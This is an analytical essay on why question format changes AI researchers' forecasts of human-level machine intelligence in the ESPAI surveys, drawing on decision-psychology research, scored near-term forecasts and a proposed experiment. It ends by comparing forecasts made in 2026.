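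### Judgements made up when asked

Psychologists developed this idea by studying what people want. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Knowing What You Want*, call it an "article of faith" among researchers that people have fairly well-defined opinions, which careful questioning can bring out. A related report, *Measuring Labile Values*, warns that when people lack well-formed values, the method of asking may do much to shape the values they express. ("Labile" means easily changed.)

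In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic reviews the best-known evidence. In one study, people in a Las Vegas casino considered pairs of bets, using chips worth 25 cents each. One bet was fairly safe, with an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other was a long shot, with a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both win 9 chips on average, and people chose each about equally often. But when they named the lowest price they would sell each bet for, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time, and even 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet did so.

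These people contradicted themselves, which no ESPAI respondent has had the chance to do across formats. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 objections that would make such results irrelevant to economics and designed experiments to address them, but the contradictions remained. Other economists eliminated them in markets where people repeated the task, got feedback and faced heavy financial penalties for inconsistency, none of which applies to AI researchers forecasting HLMI.

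Another experiment compared different groups of people, as ESPAI did. When people chose between two highway safety programs, 67% preferred the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programs with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives.

Slovic thinks many preferences don't exist until people are asked for them. He illustrates this with a story in which a baseball umpire says of pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them." He also quotes an earlier paper of his, which compares people who run surveys of what others value to architects, who help respondents build a value, rather than archaeologists, who uncover one. This challenges the case for careful interviews. If an interviewer shows Ruth her conflicting answers and she settles on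 2055, the two of them may have built that date together.

Slovic says that people construct beliefs as well as preferences, but the experiments he reviews are mostly about preferences, which have no outside standard of correctness. Forecasts of HLMI do have one, because HLMI will arrive in a particular year, or never, whatever anyone says. People can also work out a correct judgement on the spot. Few of us know offhand how many days are left until March 1, but we can count them, and we would get a matching answer if asked for weeks instead. The problem with HLMI forecasts is therefore that two ways of working out the date give different answers, not that people work it out when asked.

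People may also build their answers from firmer views. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012) argue in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* that people construct specific preferences from more basic values. Ruth may similarly have firm views about how fast computing power is growing and how hard robotics is, but never have used them to estimate a date.

### Why experts might be bad at this task

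Armstrong and Sotala (2012) argue in *How We're Predicting AI* that even an expert with a definite opinion about when AI will arrive is unlikely to have a good one. They draw on psychological research which finds that experts do best on repetitive tasks, when they quickly learn whether they were right and can break the problem into parts. Experts do badly on unique problems without feedback, especially if they have to rely on subjective judgement alone.

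Predicting human-level AI has nearly all the features of tasks that experts perform badly. Most AI experts will never get feedback on their predictions, whereas a weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. The only feature Armstrong and Sotala find clearly helpful is that everyone expects some errors. They think experts could do better by breaking the problem down, building models and making interim predictions, but that a surprising number don't. The ESPAI survey takes about 15 minutes, which leaves little time for any of this.

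They also distinguish progress that comes from hard work and money from progress that needs a new insight. Managers can predict the first kind reasonably well. Video game companies' release dates, for example, are often too optimistic but rarely absurd. Insights are much harder to predict. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to solve for about 150 years. Those mathematicians at least knew what they were trying to prove, whereas nobody knows what insight HLMI needs, if it needs one.

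Armstrong and Sotala then examined 95 predictions made since 1950. Gaps of fifty years between experts were common, and just over a third of all the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. They also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, which would suggest that expertise adds nothing. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, points out that the column they used to separate the two groups recorded how people arrived at their predictions, not whether they were experts. Some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups.

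Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted an edited version of the data again:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups do seem to differ, although each made few predictions. This doesn't show that the experts knew more, since people who expect AGI soon are probably more likely to work on it. The argument about feedback still holds because it never depended on the spreadsheet.

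### Kapoor and Narayanan's case against risk estimates

In 2024, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, appeared in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They hold that a government owes people an explanation when it limits their freedom, so it needs forecasts that someone can justify.

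Kapoor and Narayanan consider three ways to justify a forecast. A forecaster can point to similar cases, as car insurers do with past accidents. She can use a well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk from asteroids. Or she can ask people to trust her judgement because of her track record. Kapoor and Narayanan think all three fail for extinction from AI. Nothing similar has happened before, and no theory covers it. Averaging many people's guesses may not help either, because those people may share the same biases. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that policymakers should ignore surveys that simply collect researchers' opinions and report the totals.

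To show why track records fail, they imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never goes below 1%. An analyst would need on the order of a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance that the first forecaster gets the better Brier score. A good record therefore can't show whether someone who gives a 1% chance of extinction should have said one in a million.

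That problem hardly affects forecasts of dates, because the probabilities are usually much larger. If one forecaster gives 50% and another gives 30% on questions where the event happens half the time, about 70 questions would be enough for a 95% chance that the first scores better. An analyst would still have to assume that skill at those questions carries over to HLMI. Other parts of the argument apply only to extinction. For example, Kapoor and Narayanan warn that people who treat extinction as an almost infinite loss can use a tiny probability to justify nearly any policy.

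Their objections about precedent, theory and shared bias do apply to dates. HLMI has no close precedent. Some forecasters estimate its date by assuming it will need about as much computation as a human brain, an assumption Kapoor and Narayanan consider far more tenuous than those behind asteroid forecasts. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, which could make the whole field's forecasts too early.

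Forecasts of milestones also depend on how the milestones are defined. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Kapoor and Narayanan agreed with the number, but thought it meant little because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams. They do see a role for forecasts of AI benchmarks and economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record. HLMI is a more demanding standard than passing exams, but it would be much harder to tell when a machine had met it.

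Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to measure progress towards it with long, open-ended tasks. But they expect the speed at which AI transforms society to depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on how fast the technology improves. On this view, the date of HLMI is less important, because even a perfect forecast of when it becomes feasible would leave out the delay before adoption, which they think matters most.

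### Keeping only the plausible answer

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, thinks the survey's 2023 medians for HLMI (2047) and FAOL (2116) make no sense together. He would mostly accept the HLMI date as what researchers think and treat the FAOL date as "not meaningful", except when comparing it with answers to similar wordings. He suggests that researchers were probably thinking more clearly about tasks, the subject of the HLMI question.

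That may be true, but he gives no separate evidence for it, and 2047 is also closer to his own view. Readers who expect slow progress could keep 2116 and discard 2047 for the same reason. If everyone keeps the answer they find plausible, the survey can't change anyone's mind.

### Two replies to the skeptics

Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, agrees that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable", but defends collecting them. In AI Impacts' FAQ, she points out that policy already depends on guesses about the future, since a government that decides whether to rush or regulate a technology is guessing at its benefits and harms, even if nobody writes the guess down. She thinks the rough estimates of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

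This is a good reason to look at the survey, but it doesn't show that a policymaker should adopt its median. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments should choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One reader asked how they could be confident of that when the forecasts are so uncertain. They place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, but that is a political principle and doesn't show which policy is safer.

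Grace also argues that rough answers can disprove a supposed consensus. People used to say that nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and the survey showed otherwise. The same reasoning works for dates, even if respondents made up their answers on the spot. Researchers who firmly believed that HLMI was centuries away would give it a tiny chance of arriving within 40 years. In 2023, the median respondent who answered that question gave it 50%. If small changes in wording can move answers by decades, that is also evidence against a firm consensus. But the survey doesn't rule out that most researchers expect full automation of labor to take more than 50 years, since the median answer to the fixed-years question was only a 10% chance within that time.

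Adamczewski's reply to the skeptics is also that the survey needs some merging to be useful. He adds that scientists always combine things that are alike in some ways and different in others. But his argument is about what readers need, and a single date can be convenient for them even if it doesn't describe anyone's opinion.

An analyst who refuses to combine the wordings could still compare answers to the same question in different years. Between 2022 and 2023, the median forecast moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL. Between 2016 and 2022, however, it moved one year earlier for HLMI and 26 years later for FAOL, which gives no clear trend.

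### What repeated surveys show

Researchers with stable beliefs should give similar answers when asked again, unless they have learned something new. *Forecasting AI Progress* includes 49 researchers, out of 352 in the first survey, who answered questions in the same format in 2016 and 2019. The year by which the group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2062 to 2076. The expected wait therefore grew from 46 years to 57, whereas it would have fallen to 43 if the group had kept its original date.

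The change was not statistically significant, but with only 49 people, even a 14-year shift could be due to chance. The result is therefore weak evidence of either change or stability. Large changes in individual forecasts could also leave the group's date the same, for example if half of the researchers moved their dates 20 years earlier and the other half moved theirs 20 years later.

The Forecasting Research Institute has a larger sample, but it asked about AI's impact rather than when it will arrive. In the summer of 2025, LEAP panelists predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Nine months later, 264 experts and superforecasters answered again. Of these, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than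 one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

One level is a large step on this scale, so the forecasts may be less stable than they look. Someone at level 8 could move down to the level of credit cards or up to that of agriculture and still count as stable. The 74% is also hard to interpret without knowing how much panelists differed from each other. If their forecasts followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.63 levels, two panelists picked at random would be within one level of each other 74% of the time.

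### Stable answers to one question

A researcher who always gives the same answer to a question in one format may still not have a stable belief about the date. She might answer every question about probabilities by thinking of obstacles, and every question about years by imagining a breakthrough. Her answer in each format would then stay the same whenever she was asked, but the two answers would contradict each other.

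A simple model shows what repeated surveys miss. Suppose the variation in people's answers comes from three independent sources: their beliefs (B), the particular way each format affects each person (F), and random noise (N). If a person's format effects are unrelated to each other, the correlations between two answers are

same format twice: (B + F) / (B + F + N)

different formats: B / (B + F + N).

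If B is 20% of the variation, F is 60% and N is 20%, people's two answers correlate at 0.8 when the format stays the same and only 0.2 when it changes. Both studies of repeated answers used one wording, so they can't separate B from F.

The model also shows a weakness in the skeptics' case, because an effect that shifts everyone equally doesn't change either correlation. In 2023, the median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years in one format and 40 in the other. If every researcher gave exactly twice as long a wait in the second format, an analyst could predict each answer perfectly from the other, and researchers would have stable beliefs that at least one format distorts. A large gap between the averages of two groups fits this explanation as well as it fits the skeptics', so deciding between them requires answers from the same people in both formats.

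### An experiment that would decide it

Researchers could test this with about 200 AI experts. Half would first give years for HLMI, and half would first give probabilities. Four weeks later, most would switch formats. The rest would keep the same format, to show how much answers change through noise and news alone. Each person's second questionnaire would include the year or probability they gave earlier, mixed in with others, so that the researchers could compare answers without fitting curves.

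The delay gives the effects of the first question time to fade. Simon et al. (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, but returned to their original levels within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. Forecasts may behave differently, but four weeks is probably long enough.

The researchers would then show each expert her two answers and explain any conflict. She could change either answer, give a range or say she has no opinion. Four weeks later, she would answer again in a randomly chosen format, because her resolution of the conflict might be temporary, as were the preference shifts that Simon et al. studied.

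The five views lead to different expectations:

| View | First two answers | After seeing the conflict | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Differ, but the same people give early dates in both formats | New dates fall near the midpoint on average | Answers scatter around the new dates |
| Mathematical correction | Some people contradict themselves much more than others | No particular revision | People who were more coherent also do better on short-term questions |
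| Careful elicitation | Differ, often because of misreadings | People give reasons for their new dates, which don't depend on the starting format | New dates hold in both formats |
| Imprecise beliefs | Both fall within one range | Many people prefer to give a range | The range is similar in both formats |
| Skepticism | One answer barely predicts the other | New dates depend on the starting format | The gap between formats returns |

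The case for mathematical correction depends least on whether the answers are stable, because correction improves the total score even for answers that people made up. The skeptics' case depends on it most. If the answers in different formats correlated strongly and the new dates held, skeptics could no longer say that surveys create the opinions they report. They could still doubt the dates' accuracy, since a researcher who gives the same date in every format has had no more feedback than one who doesn't.

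Some experts' forecasts are probably more consistent than others'. ESPAI already asks people how much they have thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, with answers from "very little" to "a great deal". If those who had thought most gave matching answers in both formats and the others didn't, a survey could report dates from the first group and record the others as having no settled view.

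## Why the question format shifts the date, and which format is more accurate

Anyone who uses the HLMI forecasts has to weight the question formats, even if only equally. To choose better weights, an analyst needs to know which format causes the gap or which has been more accurate. Psychologists have compared similar formats since the 1970s, mostly with questions about almanac facts, and some forecasts about AI can now be checked against what happened.

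In 2023, the fixed-years group's answers implied later dates for both a 10% and a 50% chance of HLMI, and an explanation has to account for both differences.

### Numbers that the question supplies

People estimating an unfamiliar quantity often start from a number in front of them and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. The fixed-years question about HLMI gives 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone who was thinking about the next five years might take "40 years" as a hint about the timescale the researchers consider reasonable. The other format gives no years, so Ruth has to supply her own, and her first answer may become the anchor for the rest. If she starts with an early year for 10% and works upwards, her 50% and 90% years may be too early.

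A survey could test both ideas. Offering 5, 10 and 20 years should make the fixed-years group's dates earlier, and asking for the 90% year first should make the other group's dates later. Nobody seems to have tried either with AI researchers.

*New and Old Biases in Subjective Probability Distributions* (Fujii, Seaver and Edwards, 1977) found that people may also answer too low when they have to produce a number themselves. The study asked 66 psychology students about percentages, such as the share of Californians who lived in Los Angeles County. Some students were given odds and named the percentage that matched them, much as in the fixed-probabilities format. Others were given percentages and named the odds. Each question also had a reversed version, such as the share who lived elsewhere, so the typical answers to the two versions should have added up to 100%. On one question they were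 51% and 32%. The students who named percentages gave totals that were consistently too low on 14 of 18 questions and consistently too high on none. Those who named odds gave totals that were consistently too low on 5 and too high on 3.

If AI researchers also give numbers that are too small, the fixed-probabilities dates are too early. But the students' median answers fell short of 100% by only 8 points on average, spread over two answers. Only a much stronger tendency could turn 40 years into 20.

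Fujii and colleagues suspected that people avoid extreme answers, whether these are percentages or odds. If so, ESPAI respondents would give fewer distant years when asked for a year, and fewer probabilities near 0% or 100% when asked for a probability. The FAOL answers don't fit the second prediction, since the median respondent gave a 0% chance within 10 years and 2% within 20.

### An even spread over the options

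Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argue in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* that people start by giving every listed possibility the same probability and then adjust too little. The way a question divides up the possibilities therefore affects the answer. For example, people may start by giving Sunday a probability of one half if asked whether it will be the hottest day next week, because they see two possibilities, but one seventh if asked which day will be hottest. A replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supports the effect but finds that it depends more on context than the researchers had expected.

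*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such judgements as a mixture of what a person believes and an even spread. With n possibilities, a simple version is

stated probability = (1 − w) × believed probability + w × 1/n,

where w is the weight on the even spread. The fixed-years question about HLMI divides the future into four periods: up to 10 years, 10 to 20, 20 to 40, and later or never. An even spread gives each period 25%. The table compares this with the 2023 medians, with straight lines filling the gaps between the fixed-probabilities answers:

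| | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities group | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| Even spread | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Fixed-years group | 10% | 30% | 50% |

If both groups believed what the fixed-probabilities group reported, a bias toward an even spread would hardly have changed their answers, because that group's row is almost the same as the even-spread row. The fixed-years answers are much lower than both rows, so this bias can't have lowered them; it would have raised them. If the even spread had a weight of one quarter in the fixed-years answers, the beliefs behind them would be about 5%, 23% and 42%, and the real gap between the formats would be wider than the reported one.

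The account still matters for survey design. Adding "within 5 years" to the list would create a fifth period, and spreading probability evenly across the periods would then put 60% within 20 years instead of 50%. Two fixed-year surveys could therefore get different dates because they listed different years.

### Unpacking and the list of jobs

In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Spelling out what a description covers, which they called unpacking, makes the event seem more likely. People may think death from "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" is more likely than death from "natural causes", although both descriptions cover the same deaths.

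Unpacking explains little of the gap between formats, because both describe HLMI in the same words. It could help explain why respondents give later dates for FAOL than for HLMI. They reached the FAOL question only after considering several individual jobs, including a hard one of their own choice, while the HLMI question had no such list before it. The list brings to mind specific ways full automation could fail to happen. By 2060, for example, machines might still be unable to replace surgeons, AI researchers, or workers in the job the respondent named. Thinking about these possibilities may make failure seem more likely and lead respondents to give a later date.

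The direction is right, but the 2016 survey suggests that the list isn't the main cause. Grace and colleagues give the waits for a 50% chance by the region where respondents had studied as undergraduates:

| Region | Surgeon | AI researcher | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 46 years | 80 years | 131 years |
| North America | 41 years | 124 years | 169 years |
| Asia | 31 years | 109 years | 104 years |

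Respondents from North America expected HLMI in 74 years. Their date for the automation of AI researchers was 50 years later, and their date for all occupations was another 45 years after that. Among respondents from Asia, the date for AI researchers was 79 years after the date for HLMI, but the date for all occupations was slightly earlier than the date for AI researchers. That order is impossible for one coherent person but could easily result from averaging small groups. Unpacking may explain some of the North American gap between AI researchers and all occupations. It can't explain the gap between HLMI and AI researchers, because the question about AI researchers names only one job.

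These respondents had considered other jobs before they answered the question about AI researchers, so the order of the questions could still have mattered. A survey could test this by giving half the respondents the FAOL question first and putting a list of hard tasks before the HLMI question for some of the others.

### Small samples from memory

In *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007), Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Patrik Hansson explain format effects by proposing that people recall a few similar cases and treat them as typical. They do not assume that people process information in a biased way.

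Someone who has to estimate the population of Burma might think of four other Asian countries. If she is asked how likely it is that Burma has between 25 and 60 million people, she counts how many of the four fall in that range. A proportion from a small sample is about right on average. But if she is asked for a range that has a 50% chance of containing Burma's population, she reports the middle of her sample. That range is usually too narrow, because four countries usually vary less than all Asian countries do. It may also be too high or too low, because the four may be unusually large or small. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) calculates that a range produced this way would contain the true value only 34% of the time.

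In a test of the model with 40 students, half produced ranges for the populations of randomly chosen countries, and the other half judged how likely those ranges were to contain the true figure. The students who judged the ranges were overconfident by about 10 percentage points. Those who produced them were significantly more overconfident, and the judges did about as badly when they had to produce their own ranges.

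An AI researcher might likewise remember only a few technologies and how long each took. Her 10% year would then be too late and her 90% year too early. In 2023, however, the fixed-probabilities group had the earlier 10% year. Relying on a few remembered examples may help explain why its 90% year was only 50 years away, but not why its whole curve was early. Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) extended the model to single best guesses and found that people sometimes choose values they know are among the least likely. This could make individual dates erratic, but it doesn't obviously explain why they would lean early.

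Anchoring and a habit of writing small numbers could each shift a whole curve. Anchoring would make the fixed-years answers too late, because "40 years" would make people think of distant dates, while a habit of writing small numbers would make the fixed-probabilities answers too early, because people supply the number of years themselves. The size of the gap between the two formats doesn't show which explanation is right.

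### Laboratory comparisons

In a 1978 paper, David Seaver, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards compared five ways to elicit a probability distribution from non-experts. They counted surprises, meaning true values that fell in the extreme 2% of a person's distribution. When people named values for given probabilities, 34% of the true values were surprises, and when the probabilities were expressed as odds, 24% were. When people instead gave probabilities or odds for given values, only 5% were surprises, though a version with odds on a logarithmic scale produced 20%.

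Fujii and colleagues got a similar result from their 66 students. The rate of surprises was about 33% in the groups that named percentages and 4% to 6% in the groups that gave odds. But the students who gave odds did no better in the middle of their distributions. The ranges that should have held half of the true values held 35% in the groups that named percentages, and 32% and 26% in the groups that gave odds.

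The low rate of surprises is also less impressive than it looks. A true value counted as a surprise only if the student gave odds longer than 99 to 1 against it, so a student who never gave such long odds could never be surprised, however little she knew. The five percentages she saw for each question also included the correct one. In most studies of this kind, researchers know the answer when they choose the values, so their choice can give people a hint. People forecasting HLMI can't get such a hint, because no one knows when it will arrive.

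Later comparisons also favor fixed values, with some qualifications. Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson reported in 1999 that people judged the probability of stated claims fairly realistically but produced ranges that were far too narrow. Hansson and colleagues note that, in such studies, when people are supposed to be certain that their ranges contain the true value, the ranges often do so only about 40% of the time. They also point out that the earlier research had compared different tasks, since a claim such as "more than 10 million" has one limit and a range has two. They removed that difference in their own experiment, and the effect remained.

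*A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) tested two ways of using a probability wheel, a disc with a colored sector whose size represents a probability. Participants either looked for the value that matched a fixed probability or judged the probability of a fixed value. Judging the probability of fixed values was slightly but consistently more accurate and precise, and the answers were more often in a logically possible order. It was also a little faster, and most participants preferred it.

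Experts don't show the same pattern. *Assessment of probability distributions for continuous random variables* (Hora, Hora and Dodd, 1992) compared the formats among scientists and engineers taking part in a formal elicitation. For half of the almanac questions, each participant judged the probabilities of given intervals. For the other half, participants named a value that was as likely to be too high as too low, then divided each side in the same way. Both methods produced the usual overconfidence.

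Weather forecasters have done better with fixed probabilities. In a 1977 study by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, forecasters who named temperatures for given probabilities were well calibrated, and their 50% ranges contained the actual temperature 54% of the time. Colleagues who gave probabilities for fixed temperature intervals did rather poorly. Forecasters get daily feedback and may be used to thinking in degrees, so the better format could depend on which kind of number a person has practiced using.

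The laboratory evidence therefore shows a modest advantage for fixed values among people answering unfamiliar factual questions, and no clear advantage among experts. Most of it concerns facts that someone could look up or quantities that become known within days, and it bears more on whether ranges are too narrow than on whether dates are too early. For HLMI, it is a good reason to distrust the short span between the 10% and 90% years (5 and 50 years away), but a weak reason to prefer a 50% year 40 years away over one 20 years away.

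### Forecasts that have come due

Respondents to the 2016 ESPAI also forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones narrower than HLMI, such as folding laundry as fast as a shop employee. They expected AI to reach 20 of them within ten years, by the summer of 2026.

In a scoring exercise in early 2023, these forecasts did fairly well, and they would have scored worse if all the dates had been much earlier or later. The exercise used the fixed-probabilities answers because the earliest date in the fixed-years format, ten years after the forecasts, was still three years away. One commenter expected the fixed-years answers to score worse. Another doubted that the fixed-years answers were systematically later and compared ten milestones for which the two formats could be matched at ten years. The fixed-probabilities answer was earlier for five, the same for three and later for two.

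This check is too small to overturn the result from the full survey, in which the researchers saw a format effect in all their prediction questions. Each milestone had only 24 to 52 respondents, divided between the formats. Leaving out the three ties, five of the seven remaining milestones differed in the expected direction, and at least five would do so 23% of the time if there were no effect. But the check suggests that the effect is smaller or less regular for narrow, near-term milestones than for HLMI.

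Since then, AI has progressed in mathematics far faster than the experts expected. In 2016 they gave AI even odds of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for university students, in about 34 years. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, reports a similar miss in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He looks at the 2024 round of ESPAI, whose results AI Impacts put online in September 2026, and gives the median date for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, as about 2054. OpenAI published its AI's solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

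Other forecasts were closer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, scored the forecasts that 421 people had made for the end of 2025:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, expert baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
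| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Half of these forecasters expected HLMI by 2030, so they were not typical, but they still underestimated revenue by almost half. The question may have anchored them by supplying an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But Epoch AI calculates that the correct figure was about $6.4 billion, and even tripling that, as the more optimistic respondents might have done, gives only $19.2 billion.

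LEAP's median expert expected AI to take until 2030 to reach a score on hard programming problems that it reached soon after the survey closed. AI is also progressing faster than LEAP's forecasts for the end of 2026. In spring 2026, the panel forecast the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long they take a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before that survey closed, the evaluation group METR measured a new model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

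Todd compares several groups over 18 months and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, most of what leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months. However, most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far.

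### Why late forecasts flatter the earlier format

These results seem to favor the fixed-probabilities format. If AI keeps arriving sooner than people forecast, the format that gives earlier dates will usually be closer. If HLMI also arrives sooner than forecast, the fixed-probabilities group's 2023 median forecast of 20 years will have been closer than the other group's 40.

But any method that produces earlier dates would look more accurate for the same reason. Halving every date would have improved the forecasts about mathematics, and so would surveying only the respondents who expected the fastest progress, even though neither method requires any knowledge of which advances come first.

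A score can mislead. For example, suppose eight of ten milestones happen by a certain date. In the fixed-years format, people give 40% to each of those eight and 10% to each of the other two. In the fixed-probabilities format, their answers imply 70% for each of the ten.

| Answers | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Fixed years: 40% and 10% | 0.29 |
| Fixed probabilities: 70% for everything | 0.17 |
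| Fixed years, with 30 points added to each answer | 0.10 |

The fixed-probabilities answers score better than the original fixed-years answers, but they don't separate the milestones that happened from those that didn't. The fixed-years answers do, and they score best once an analyst corrects their overall bias. Faster progress than expected is therefore a much stronger reason to move the forecast dates earlier, whichever format produced them, than to trust one format over the other.

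Accuracy on near-term forecasts may be weak evidence about HLMI. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but were about as accurate overall as people who expected it later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think that benchmarks are a poor guide to when machines will be able to do every task.

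Also, few of the recent forecasts used either ESPAI format. The questions about benchmarks and revenue usually fixed a date and asked for a score or a sum of money. The answers show that people underestimated progress, but not whether asking for years or for probabilities caused the underestimate.

### Scoring the two formats

The 2016 ESPAI is now old enough for a direct comparison of the two formats' accuracy. Grace and colleagues collected the answers in May and June 2016, so the earliest date in the fixed-years milestone questions passed in the summer of 2026. Researchers could score both formats' forecasts for that date, using the fixed-years group's probabilities directly and fitting a curve to the years the other group gave.

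A fair comparison of the two formats' accuracy would have to include the milestones that AI had not reached. Scoring only the milestones that have already happened would count mostly early arrivals, which favors the format that gives earlier dates. The judges who decide whether AI has reached a milestone should not see the forecasts, because some of the definitions leave room for argument. For example, one milestone requires AI to explain its moves in a computer game in a way that "feels concise and complete to a layman".

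The researchers should also report how well each format separates the milestones that happened from those that didn't, after correcting for the format's overall bias. They could estimate that correction on half the milestones and test it on the other half, then swap the halves.

Thirty-two milestones are probably too few to show which format is more accurate. If, for example, one format gives probabilities of 50% and the other 40%, and half of the events happen, it takes about 270 independent questions for a 95% chance that the better format gets the better score. The milestones also aren't independent, since one advance in training methods can bring several forward at once.

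A panel such as LEAP could collect enough questions sooner. It could randomly assign its members either to name the month by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, or to give the probability that it happens within 6, 12 and 24 months. The questions should include subjects on which forecasters have been too quick to expect change, such as public concern about AI, as well as those on which they have been too slow. If the same format were more accurate on both, its advantage couldn't come from producing earlier dates.

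## What policy should do with forecasts that contradict each other

A government can't put off its decisions about AI until researchers agree on how to ask about HLMI. In December 2026 it has to decide, for example, how much to spend on security at AI laboratories or on support for displaced workers, and the forecasts it might use range from next year to the next century.

### The forecasts in December 2026

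The shortest forecasts come from people who build AI or follow it full time. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecast two milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. The second is "top-expert-dominating" AI, which beats the best experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts "Minimal AGI", an agent that can do the mental tasks people typically can, in an estimate reported by the news site Digg in November. His co-founder Demis Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. The AI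 researcher Ege Erdil, whom Patel (2026) interviewed in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gives a later date.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
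| Hassabis, 2026 | AGI | Within two to three years |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| ESPAI, 2023 | HLMI | Median of 2047 |
| LEAP, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| ESPAI, 2023 | FAOL | Median of 2116 |

Much of this spread comes from definitions. HLMI and FAOL include physical work, which a superhuman AI researcher would not have to do, and LEAP's date is for when the panel is convinced. The conditions also differ, since Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development.

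Definitions can't explain all of the disagreement, though. Top-expert-dominating AI is a harder standard than LEAP's AGI, which only has to beat a 90th-percentile professional at most non-physical tasks, so it should arrive later. Yet Lifland and colleagues give top-expert-dominating AI at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028, while the LEAP medians imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (a quarter of the 80% chance that it comes before 2100). Part of the difference may be due to news that came out after LEAP's survey closed in May. Lifland and colleagues were reacting mainly to METR's November estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to.

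Some forecasters also disagree about the same question. In Patel's interview, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, AI would rapidly improve itself until it was more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%.

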